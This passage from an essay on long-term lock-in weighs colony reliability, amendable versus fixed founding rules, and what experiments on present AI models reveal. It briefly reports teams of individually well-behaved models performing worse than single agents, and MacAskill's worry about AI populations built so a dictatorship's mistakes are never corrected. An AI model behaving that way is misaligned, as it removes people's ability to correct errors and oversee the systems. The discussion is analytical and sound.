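For some goals, more colonies would increase the risk. If each of 1,000 colonies has an independent 0.1% chance of abandoning the institution's goal, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. This hardly matters if the goal is to preserve a culture, because hundreds of other colonies would still preserve it. But one failure may be enough to defeat the goal of preventing anyone from using a weapon that could destroy all the colonies. MacAskill thinks that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case one failed colony would be less dangerous to the others, but he notes that such advantages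 for defenders have always been temporary.

MacAskill's broader claim, that events this century could permanently affect how good the future is, requires less reliability than a safeguard does, because a safeguard has to keep doing a particular job. A world led by the United States and one led by China, for example, might both change greatly over time and still turn out differently.

### What present AI can tell us about later systems

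Experiments on present models can disprove general claims, such as that well-behaved agents always make a well-behaved team. They can't give a failure rate for systems nobody has built, and they don't even show a clear trend as models become more capable. Srinivasan and colleagues, who tested only Claude models, found large gaps between teams and single agents on the sepsis task for the three most capable models, but gaps of only about one and five percentage points for two less capable ones. On the news task, the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the smallest gap.

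This means that results from today's models could not show that an AI-run safeguard was ready to be locked in. It doesn't refute Forethought's argument, which is about what a rich institution could achieve with much better tools and no commercial pressure.

### Making a mistake permanent

An institution stable enough to prevent catastrophe could also preserve a terrible mistake. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, agrees with Forethought that digital error correction could preserve values almost perfectly, but worries that it would make bad regimes last longer. A digital ruler might never change, whereas past dictatorships changed when new leaders took over. MacAskill adds that a dictator could design a population of AI systems to support the regime, so that nobody in it would want to correct its mistakes. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he warned against locking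 in today's best guesses because they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

Formation Research suggests weakening such a regime's AI by adding random errors to it, restarting it regularly or giving it a limited lifespan. These measures would also make a good safeguard less reliable. Forethought prefers an institution that resists all changes except those made in ways its founders endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. This would let people correct mistakes, but it would also give them a way to abolish the safeguard.

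Suppose there is a 10% chance that the founding rules contain a disastrous mistake. If nobody can change the rules, any such mistake is permanent. If people can amend them, they will correct the mistake, but once in 100,000 years on average somebody will use an amendment to abolish the safeguard. The chance of losing the safeguard this way is about 1% over 1,000 years, 9.5% over 10,000 and over 99.99% over a million. Amendable rules are therefore much safer than fixed ones for the first few thousand years, but less safe over a million.

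An institution could try to get both benefits by starting with flexible rules and making them harder to change as it became more confident in them. Forethought expects that stability could grow gradually in this way. Hanson is wary of the authority this would require. MacAskill's book proposed a long period of reflection before humanity commits to any values, and Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect that period could lock in its own values instead. Even if it didn't, mistakes that appeared only after the flexible period ended would be very hard to correct.
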